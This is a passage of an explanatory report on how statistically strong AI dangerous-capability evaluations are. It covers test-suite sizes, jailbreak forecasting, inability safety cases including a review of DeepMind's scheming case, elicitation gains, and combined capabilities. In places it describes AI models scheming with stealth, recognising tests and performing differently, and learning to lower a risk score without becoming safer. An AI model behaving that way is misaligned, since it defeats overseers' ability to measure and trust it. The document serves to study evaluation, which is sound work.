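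The algebra is easy to check, and Kaur describes it as elementary and traces it back to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur chose plausible values for the harm rates because published estimates for leading models are sparse. The conclusion for any real category of harm depends on which row of the table it belongs in.

The same formula shows why a good attack gives more evidence than a long list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert's campaign would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign gives Λ = 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, one failure gives only 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. A campaign counts as one trial even if the expert tries a hundred approaches, because the expert chooses each approach based on how the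 last one went.

Testers can estimate the 90% by running the campaign against a model that they know has the capability. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their tests detect the capability. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much evidence a campaign that finds nothing gives, because weak elicitation would also find nothing.

### Eight test suites

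Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, using each suite's number of prompts but assuming the same harm rates for all eight.

At a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep false certification below 5%. Seven of the eight suites have that many, and the other, XSTest, has 250. None has enough for a harm rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would get a clean result 73% of the time on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, and 12% of the time on the largest suite, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench.

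The suites are worse at showing that a new model is safer than an old one. Safety reports often include claims that a harm rate was halved. If the true rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, XSTest would detect the improvement 15% of the time, AdvBench 23% and SafetyBench 59%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A suite large enough to put an upper limit on one model's harm rate can therefore be far too small to compare two models.

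The audit treats suites alike even when they measure different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Neither measures harmful answers, so their figures in the audit describe what a suite of the same size could show if it did.

The results are also optimistic, because they treat every prompt as an independent trial. Suite designers often write many variants of one template, and a model that refuses the first variant will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing n by a design effect:

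1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then give about as much evidence as 150 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

Published figures rarely allow this adjustment. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate what share of prompts are risky, but not how often users would receive a harmful response. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information on how far the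 trials depended on each other.

### Testing whether a capability is rare enough

No number of trials can show that a success rate is exactly zero. A policy can instead set a threshold p₀ and require evidence that the true rate is below it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers assume that the rate is at least p₀, and reject that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be unlikely if the rate were p₀.

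If no trial succeeds, a tester needs at least 299 trials to conclude at the 5% level that the success rate is below 1%. This calculation uses the rule of three in reverse, starting from the threshold to find the number of trials. The test also works when there are occasional successes. With one success, the tester needs at least 473 trials to reach the same conclusion.

A short test can fail a model that should pass. If a model's true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, it has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials. The test's power is the chance that an acceptable model passes. To raise the power to 95% for this model, testers need about 628 trials and must allow up to two successes.

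Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their conclusions that a capability was absent, given the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Testers can save trials by stopping early, as long as they fix the stopping rule in advance. In a sequential probability ratio test, they update a likelihood ratio after every trial and stop when it reaches an upper or lower boundary. Suppose they are testing a success rate of 1% against one of 0.1%. Each failure multiplies the ratio by about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. With standard boundaries for 5% error rates in both directions, testers can accept the lower rate after about 326 failures in a row, and a single success adds about 250 trials to that number. If the true rate is 0.1%, they need roughly 400 trials on average, compared with 628 in a fixed-length test.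 This is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

Testing many capabilities creates more chances for error. If a model had 20 dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, and testers accepted a 5% error on each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one would be 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, which lowers it to 0.25% per test. At a threshold of 1%, each capability then requires 597 clean trials instead of 299. The increase is moderate because the number of trials per capability grows with the logarithm of the number of capabilities.

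Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, which sorts the test results from strongest to weakest and compares them with progressively less strict limits. It is less demanding than Bonferroni but requires assumptions about how the results depend on each other. In its basic form, it can only show that at least one capability is below its threshold. Identifying which ones are below takes a further procedure.

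A developer needs to correct for running 20 tests if it chooses safeguards capability by capability, because any single wrong clearance removes a safeguard. It doesn't need the correction if it releases a model without safeguards only when all 20 tests are clean. If even one of the 20 capabilities is above its threshold, that capability's own test will come back clean at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other 19 to be clean can only lower the chance of a wrong release. This 5% limit doesn't cover dangerous capabilities that aren't among the 20 tested.

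### When the harder tests do not exist

These calculations all assume that someone has built a test for the capability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests for the more dangerous levels are weak or missing. They place danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10. Testers can't see a model's true level, so they estimate it as the highest level that any test has detected. A model can't pass a test above its true level, so the estimate is a lower bound.

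Each part of the scale has a detection rate r, which is higher where testing is better. The probability that testers detect nothing between some level a and the true level y is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from a to y

A detection rate of 0.5 per unit of danger reproduces the figures for the weaker of the two published scenarios. At that rate, if the danger threshold is 5 and the model's true level is 10, testers miss the crossing with probability exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If the rate instead falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests, that probability rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 40%. If the threshold itself lies well inside the poorly tested region, the probability exceeds 80%.

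The estimate also falls further below the true level as models improve. In the same scenario, the average gap is about 1.9 when the true level is 6 and about 4.6 when it is 10. If there were no tests above level 6, the estimate could never exceed 6. Every further increase in danger would widen the gap, and testers would see only that the results had stopped changing.

Bova and colleagues also tried moving the testing effort to levels above 6. Testers then had a good chance of eventually finding the most dangerous models, but little warning as models approached the threshold. Their results therefore support dividing effort between the next level up and the most severe levels.

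Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and assume that tests never give false alarms. The single scale is a larger simplification, because the invented model N, which combined one model's hacking skill with another's autonomy, has no obvious place on it.

### Forecasting from near misses

A clean result records only that every attempt to elicit the dangerous behaviour failed, though some attempts come closer to succeeding than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast dangerous responses that have not yet appeared. It gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the dangerous behaviour. A jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training) may fail on the first attempt and still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

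Extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict rare floods from ordinary river records, describes how the largest values in a sample tend to grow with sample size. Jones and colleagues use this theory by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare those scores are, then extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

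In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.01%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so the second is two thirds of the first. If the score follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm by the same factor. The next two logarithms are then about −6.1 and −4.1, which give probabilities of 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer whose 1,000 jailbreak attempts all failed could use this method to predict whether jailbreaks would succeed at larger scale.

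Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries that asked for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are dangerous because they give a developer false confidence.

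The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, but real ones may be millions of times larger. Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ.

The method did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the evaluation set.

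They trace such errors to the assumptions that scores continue along a straight line beyond the tested range and that the evaluation includes the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. If a risky kind of query is too rare to appear in the evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment, the line doesn't account for it. This may be why the original results looked better. Jones and colleagues had a model write the queries for each substance from a standard instruction, so their queries were probably more alike than those of real users.

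Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training needs many examples of the rare attacks, and a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking with measurements not used in training.

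Other methods estimate the probability of a rare event by making it happen more often and then correcting for that. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample responses from an unsafe version of a model and reweight them by how likely the original model is to produce them. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of about 0.01% for a given query, whereas 500 ordinary clean trials would only give an upper limit of 0.6%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a related technique that learns which inputs tend to cause failures and samples more of them.

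Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, and repeat. If they keep the most extreme tenth three times and 30% of the final group counts as the rare event, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave responses that were far too long.

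Such methods can in principle go below Kaur's floor of 1.4 in 100,000, which applies to counting independent successes and failures. But they need extra information, such as an unsafe version of the model or a measure of how close each attempt came. Progress towards a working cyberattack is harder to grade than the length of a response, and attempts to grade it have had mixed results. One approach divides a long task into milestones and estimates the chance of passing each. Research listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that this underestimates the true success rate on many realistic tasks. A second approach, having an expert pick the best of several options at each step, underestimated it even more.

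### When the tested conditions are not the ones that matter

The rule of three, the likelihood ratio, the hypothesis tests and the extreme-value forecasts all rely on independent trials drawn from the conditions that matter. The detection-rate model does so indirectly, because a test's detection rate holds only under particular conditions. Clustered trials are not independent, but testers can partly correct for this. A change in conditions is a worse problem, because clean trials under the old conditions give no information about the new conditions.

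Suppose a fraction w of real use takes place under conditions that the tests did not cover, such as another language or a new tool. The overall harm rate is then

(1 − w) × p_tested + w × p_untested

A clean result on 520 prompts limits p_tested to 0.57%, but p_untested could still be as high as 100%. If w, the share of use that happens under untested conditions, is 5%, the highest overall rate consistent with the data is about 5.5%, almost ten times the limit from the rule of three. Ten million more clean trials under the old conditions would lower it only to 5%. If a developer connects every copy of the model to a new tool, w is 100% and the old trials set no limit on the overall rate.

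That is the worst case, and p_untested will often be low, but the claim that it is low needs support, such as a theory of how the model works or a test under the new conditions. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another suite of harmful requests, resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble a sample of 9,089 real user queries. This does not settle how relevant the suites are, because they imitate attackers and the sample came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing suites.

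Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of such a change in their password game. When they evaluated a model only on the mildest kind of attack and then exposed it to the other kinds, the squared error of the extreme-value forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. The improved sampling methods have the same weakness. Eshra and colleagues found that their probabilities varied substantially with the source of the prompts, and warn against reading these probabilities as estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

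Developers can reduce the problem by drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. Jones and colleagues suggest both, but point out that attackers adapt to each model and users find new applications as models improve. Past queries come from people using an earlier model with the tools it had then.

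## When failing a test shows that a model is unable

Thousands of trials without a success can establish that a model fails the tasks in a test. To show that a model which fails those tasks is harmless, a developer also needs an inability argument, which connects a particular harm to a particular test.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out such an argument for cyberattacks. One of the harms they consider is that someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses a model to break into critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. In simplified form, the argument has four steps:

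1. To help with this attack, the model would have to be good at finding and exploiting security holes.
2. Capture-the-flag puzzles, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, measure those skills.
3. The model does badly on the puzzles, even after evaluators have tried hard to elicit its best performance.
4. The model therefore can't turn a non-expert into a more dangerous attacker.

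The puzzles are proxy tasks that evaluators can safely set and grade in place of the real crime. "Badly" means that a non-expert using the model still performs worse than a cybersecurity apprentice, the next most skilled kind of attacker.

### What each step takes for granted

Working out which capabilities a harm requires assumes that evaluators know the practical ways to cause it. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But governments keep some methods secret, and an AI system may find one that no person has considered. Goemans and colleagues want the developer to watch for entirely new kinds of attack after release instead of relying on advance testing, revise the argument when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Taking a model offline doesn't work if people have already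 downloaded it.

Proxy tasks are informative only if a model that fails them would also fail at the real task. A model that lacks the tested skill may still succeed at the real task in a way that doesn't require it. Evaluators also have to know which scores are worrying. To find out, they need people of different skill levels to attempt the same tasks, but volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers. Evaluators under commercial pressure may also be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly on.

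The claim that a model failed under strong elicitation assumes that nobody else will get much more out of it. Under the demanding standard that Goemans and colleagues describe, evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. Spurious failures are those unrelated to the capability being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of agents held up by CAPTCHAs, which a human accomplice could solve in seconds. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. Evaluators can probably outdo an amateur, but a state might fine-tune the model on its own secret collection of software vulnerabilities.

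Finally, concluding that a system cannot do harm in use because it failed the tests assumes that nothing relevant will change. *Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier account of such arguments, separately requires that systems remain incapable even as they learn or as people modify them during deployment. It also requires that they fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that they be too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published them without restrictions.

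Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. If each of the four steps independently had a 90% chance of being sound, the whole argument would have about a 66% chance (0.9^4) of being sound. Raising that to 95% would take almost 99% confidence in every step. If the argument is unsound, the model could be either safe or dangerous.

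### Two premises behind the tests

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two premises that safety arguments based on evaluations often rely on. The first is that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it doesn't show in testing. The second is that evaluators will see precursor capabilities, milder abilities that appear before the dangerous ones.

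Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the first premise is defensible in principle when the danger is human misuse. Evaluators then only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to do harmful work. They can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the model or the company publishes it. When the danger is a system acting on its own against its developers' wishes, evaluators have no human attackers to compare themselves with. The system might use abilities that no tester knew how to elicit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the premise in that case.

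The second premise requires that a model can't acquire the dangerous capability without the precursor, and that the gap between them is long enough for someone to notice the precursor first. Suppose a company tests in January and July. If the precursor appears in March and the dangerous capability in May, even flawless tests won't detect the precursor until July, when the model already has the dangerous capability. A single improvement in training could also produce both at once.

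A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. Development would stop if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions can't be justified well today, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would halt work on high-risk systems now. Someone who rejects that consequence could still adopt the requirement to publish, which would at least reveal whether a developer had assumed, for example, that nobody would steal the model.

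### A model that is only a table

A thought experiment shows that more testing of the same kind can't replace these assumptions. A look-up table containing every question on a biology test and its correct answer would get full marks, but it couldn't answer any other question. Another model could check whether each question comes from the test and, if so, pass it to a component that can't answer biology questions. This model would fail the whole test but still be dangerous, because it would answer every other question as an expert would.

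A black-box evaluation uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so on this test it can't distinguish the table from an expert, or the second model from an ignorant one. Adding more questions doesn't help, because one can always imagine a longer table or a more thorough check.

Real models aren't built like this, but the evidence for that comes from how developers train models and how models usually handle unfamiliar questions, not from the test results. A developer who relies on this evidence can state it and let others examine it. Real models may also recognise tests and perform differently in them.

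### Higher scores from the same model

A model that fails today may succeed next month, as GPT-4 did with Minecraft, if it is given better prompts or tools, fine-tuning or more time to work. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model then exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

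More recent measurements show that the gains vary greatly from task to task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute raised the limit on how many tokens (fragments of words) six leading models could process per task, and let the models submit further answers after the first. The models dated from May 2025 to March 2026. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except for the first HealthBench gain, which is on that test's own scoring scale.

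| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | New limit | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from further answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
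| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap and can't be added together, because models spent part of the larger allowance on further answers. Higher limits produced only small gains on the two software tests, partly because the original limits were already generous. That explanation doesn't fit HealthBench, where a limit more than 600 times as high made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems.

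On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. This difference matters for judging misuse because a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, whereas somebody following instructions for a biological weapon may not.

McFadyen and colleagues also analyzed earlier results from ten models on 71 hacking puzzles. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this allowance was too small to show where their performance would level off. Newer models also tended to do better with large allowances. A test that keeps the same small limit year after year could therefore underestimate each generation by more than the last.

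Scaffolding has effects of similar size. Starace (2026), *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three kinds of scaffolding on GAIA, a set of general office-style tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 points depending on the scaffolding, or by 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault are included. The accuracy of GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. The simplest scaffolding also came with a different web tool, so the tools may explain part of the gap. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because an attacker can change both the scaffolding and the tools.

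Starace also cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in a software benchmark with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation.

It isn't clear whether better models depend less on scaffolding. Starace predicted that they would, but among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from scaffolding on the harder questions. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. In 72 runs, a stronger model built scaffolding for a weaker one on tasks that involved working out what other people believe. The gains were large, but they shrank as the weaker model improved, because it left fewer errors to correct. The two findings are compatible if the gain from scaffolding depends on how much room for improvement a test leaves, and a model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities has plenty of room.

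The experiment also suggests that old test results can become outdated when a company releases a stronger model. People can use the new model to write scaffolding for weaker models already in circulation, which may have been judged safe based on earlier tests. Even with this scaffolding, the weaker models failed some of the hardest tasks, such as tracking several layers of belief when somebody is lying.

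*Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes from such gaps that a claim about a model's capabilities is really about a testing set-up if it leaves out how testers elicited those capabilities.

### An outside review of a real inability argument

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming is one of the most detailed inability arguments a developer has published. The company reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the setting it runs in, to cause severe harm by scheming. Its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both.

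Six outside reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on this argument and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. They first read the safety case separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then broke it into claims, arguments and evidence, looked for objections to every part, and built their own description of the system in use. They graded in words how strongly the test results supported each claim, because they thought likelihood ratios would be too subjective.

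They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities on the company's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in real use. One reason was that negative results give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and better scaffolding might raise that bound. The tests were also less varied than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task.

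The reviewers' other main concern was that the company had mostly tested the model by itself. In use, the surrounding system can supply information that the model couldn't have worked out alone, so a poor score for the model is weak evidence of what the whole system can do. The reviewers said the deployed system had eleven components and the tests covered one of them.

They also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had tried to hide anything. A single ordinary change can therefore do enormous damage when controls fail, but the example doesn't show that a model could cause such damage deliberately without anyone stopping it.

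The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which is a standard way to guard against wishful thinking but makes a favourable verdict less likely. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on a release or had published it as research. They praised the argument as unusually explicit. The company had itself listed many of the objections, including the possibility that better scaffolding would raise the scores.

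### What company reports leave unexplained

Most developers publish much less of their reasoning. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 critique by Zach Stein-Perlman, examines the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic issued with their models. His main complaint is that the companies gave results and a conclusion but usually didn't explain how the results led to the conclusion.

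OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. OpenAI said o3's performance on one was nearing the test's maximum useful score, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. The company still concluded that o3 had not crossed its threshold for helping novices create biological threats, without saying what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it hadn't ruled out dangerous biological capabilities in Opus 4, so the comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is safe. Stein-Perlman was more satisfied with Google DeepMind's hacking results, which were low enough to suggest safety, though the company didn't give its thresholds.

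He also gives what he calls cherry-picked examples of weak elicitation. Anthropic's testers got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude Sonnet on a set of AI research tasks, but METR had previously got 0.51 from the same version on those tasks. Anthropic said the two scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

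The critique doesn't show that any of these models was dangerous. A company may have good reasons that it keeps private, especially about biology, where details could help an attacker. But outsiders can't check an inability argument if its middle steps are missing.

### A forecast that inability arguments would fail

In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year" because models would become able to take dangerous actions. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported his forecast and described how quickly the tests were losing their value. In a benchmark released in July 2024, human experts with internet access corrected about 79% of the errors in laboratory instructions. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview could correct 75%.

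The forecast was largely right about biology for the most advanced models. Several developers added precautionary safeguards in that area during 2025, and Anthropic's models had entered its "zone of ambiguity" by early 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols.

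The argument that AI systems are safe because they are unable to hack has also weakened. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish.

But the forecast was too broad. In February 2026 Anthropic could still place Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automating AI research, and Google DeepMind's 2026 policy still allows inability arguments. A model much less capable than the leading ones may also be unable to do things that they can.

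*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had anticipated a slower version of this change, in which early safety cases would rely on inability and later ones would have to argue that dangerous capabilities wouldn't lead to unacceptable harm. One way is a control argument, which holds that the safeguards around the system prevent it from causing the harm. Evaluators then test the safeguards as well as the model.

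### When failure is still good evidence

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They are right if "establish" means prove, but failing a test is still evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers' methods usually bring out that capability in models that have it. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to document their elicitation methods, share transcripts of individual runs for independent review, and set thresholds low enough that a later improvement wouldn't make the model dangerous.

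The measured gains suggest how wide such a margin has to be. Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% on a hacking test dangerous, and a model scores 45% with one simple scaffold. A gain like the 28 points in Starace's experiment would take it past the threshold. A model that scores 10% would need an unusually large gain of 50 points, but GPT-4 Turbo gained 66 points from new scaffolding at its first attempt. A wide margin is much more reassuring if the testers have already used good scaffolding, long runs and repeated attempts, because the score then includes most of the easy gains.

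A low score is also better evidence of inability if it has stopped rising than if it is still rising. In one of the simulated network attacks, a 32-step one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before it had used its allowance of 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. They caution that different scaffolding or tools might still produce larger gains.

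Failing easy tests also leaves a margin for error, and a far larger one than failing only the hardest tests. AI Lab Watch reports that when other researchers raised the success rate on one set of Meta's hacking tests from 5% to 100%, the model still had no dangerous hacking abilities. Those tests were much easier than a dangerous attack, so a model that failed them after testers had tried seriously to get it to pass would have been a long way from causing harm.

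Even a strong result needs an expiry date. Google DeepMind expected its argument to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for up to four months. The reviewers also wanted the company to tie that period to specific events, such as a model update, new scaffolding or a wider deployment. An engineer about to connect the model to a new tool would then know that somebody has to reassess the argument first.

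## How capabilities combine and how many combinations tests reach

A new tool can invalidate an earlier argument that an AI system is incapable of a task, because many tasks require several things at once. Similarly, a bank's safe-deposit box opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's key, so someone who tried each key alone would conclude that neither works.

Some harmful tasks have a conjunctive dependency, which means that they need several capabilities together. For example, to send every customer of a shop a false invoice that mentions their last order, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) must write a convincing message (A), read the shop's order records (B) and send email (C). Each capability may be present or absent, so there are eight possible combinations, and only the one with all three is dangerous. A tester who examined each capability alone and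 then each pair would get six clean results without trying all three together.

Testing capabilities separately works well when any one of them is enough to cause harm. If a burglar can get in through either the door or the window, someone who checks each one will find both weaknesses.

### Three capabilities and one rule

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes an AI system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule names the capabilities it needs and the ones it unlocks. To find everything the system can do, Spera applies every rule whose requirements the system meets, adds the unlocked capabilities to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera calls the final set the closure and counts a system as safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

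The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden. It has one rule: u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. One agent has u₁ and another has u₂. Their closures are

closure of {u₁} = {u₁}

closure of {u₂} = {u₂}

closure of {u₁, u₂} = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each agent is safe alone because it lacks a capability the rule requires. When the two agents pool their capabilities, the rule applies and they reach f. This proves the theorem that combining two safe sets of capabilities does not always give a safe set.

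The "and" in the rule is essential. If every rule needed only one capability, f would trace back, rule by rule, to a single starting capability. Any agent with that capability could have reached f alone, so it would not have been safe in the first place.

Another example from the same work is booking a trip to Paris. An agent that starts with only the ability to understand the customer's request can also search for flights, search for hotels and check visa rules, for a total of four capabilities. An agent that starts with only the customer's profile, including payment methods, can do nothing further. An agent that starts with both can reach all twelve capabilities in the example, including issuing a flight reservation. Someone who tested the first two agents separately would have seen only five of the twelve.

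Spera calls the three-capability counterexample "intentionally minimal" and concedes that the underlying observation is old. Security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions that are harmless separately. Spera adds a precise version for AI systems built from components, and the conclusion that checking each component gives no formal guarantee about the whole. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a similar result for agents that exchange messages. They conclude that complete verification is impossible, but do not conclude that safe agents are impossible.

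### What the theorem leaves open about real models

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, but it doesn't show how often they make a dangerous one. Most pairs of office tools probably don't.

Spera found conjunctive dependencies in 383 (42.6%) of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public collections. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure shows that agents often need several things at once, but it doesn't measure how often the result is harmful. An automated rule identified the dependencies in the larger collection. Two people checked a tenth of that collection's sequences by hand and agreed well with each other. Spera had not yet repeated the count on two more collections, as planned.

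The framework also requires somebody to write down the rules, and nobody has a complete list for a language model's skills and tools. A missing rule leads to the same false reassurance as a missing test. With a complete list, a computer could check a system quickly by working out its closure. A developer could also find every dangerous rule for which the system lacks exactly one part, and take particular care before adding that part.

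In Spera's framework, adding a capability can never make a system safer. This rule suits tools such as email or a web browser, but not a component that blocks harmful actions, because adding one may make the system safer. A developer who wanted to include safeguards would need a different kind of rule.

Readers should check the other theorems in the work before using them. According to one, a capability never unlocks more when added to a larger set than when added to a smaller one. The counterexample contradicts this, because adding u₂ to the empty set gives one capability, while adding it to {u₁} gives two, u₂ and f. The theorem about combining safe sets doesn't depend on this claim. Separate tests can underestimate what capabilities unlock together because of this increasing gain.

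### How a combination can appear suddenly

The counterexample treats each capability as either present or absent. But real models perform a skill more or less reliably, and small improvements in reliability can turn a long task from nearly impossible into routine.

Suppose a task has 32 steps, like one of the simulated network attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses. The model must complete every step, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. Its chance of completing the task is then

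p × p × … × p = p³²

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model that is 90% reliable on each step makes an average of 3.2 errors in 32 steps, so a run without any error is rare. At 99%, the average is 0.32 errors, and most runs have none. An improvement from 90% to 99% looks modest on a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on the whole task more than twentyfold.

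A tester who runs the whole task 20 times with the 90% model has about an even chance of seeing no successes. That result would not show how close the model is to the steep part of the curve. Testing single steps would give earlier warning, because 100 trials of one step are usually enough to distinguish a 90% success rate from 99%.

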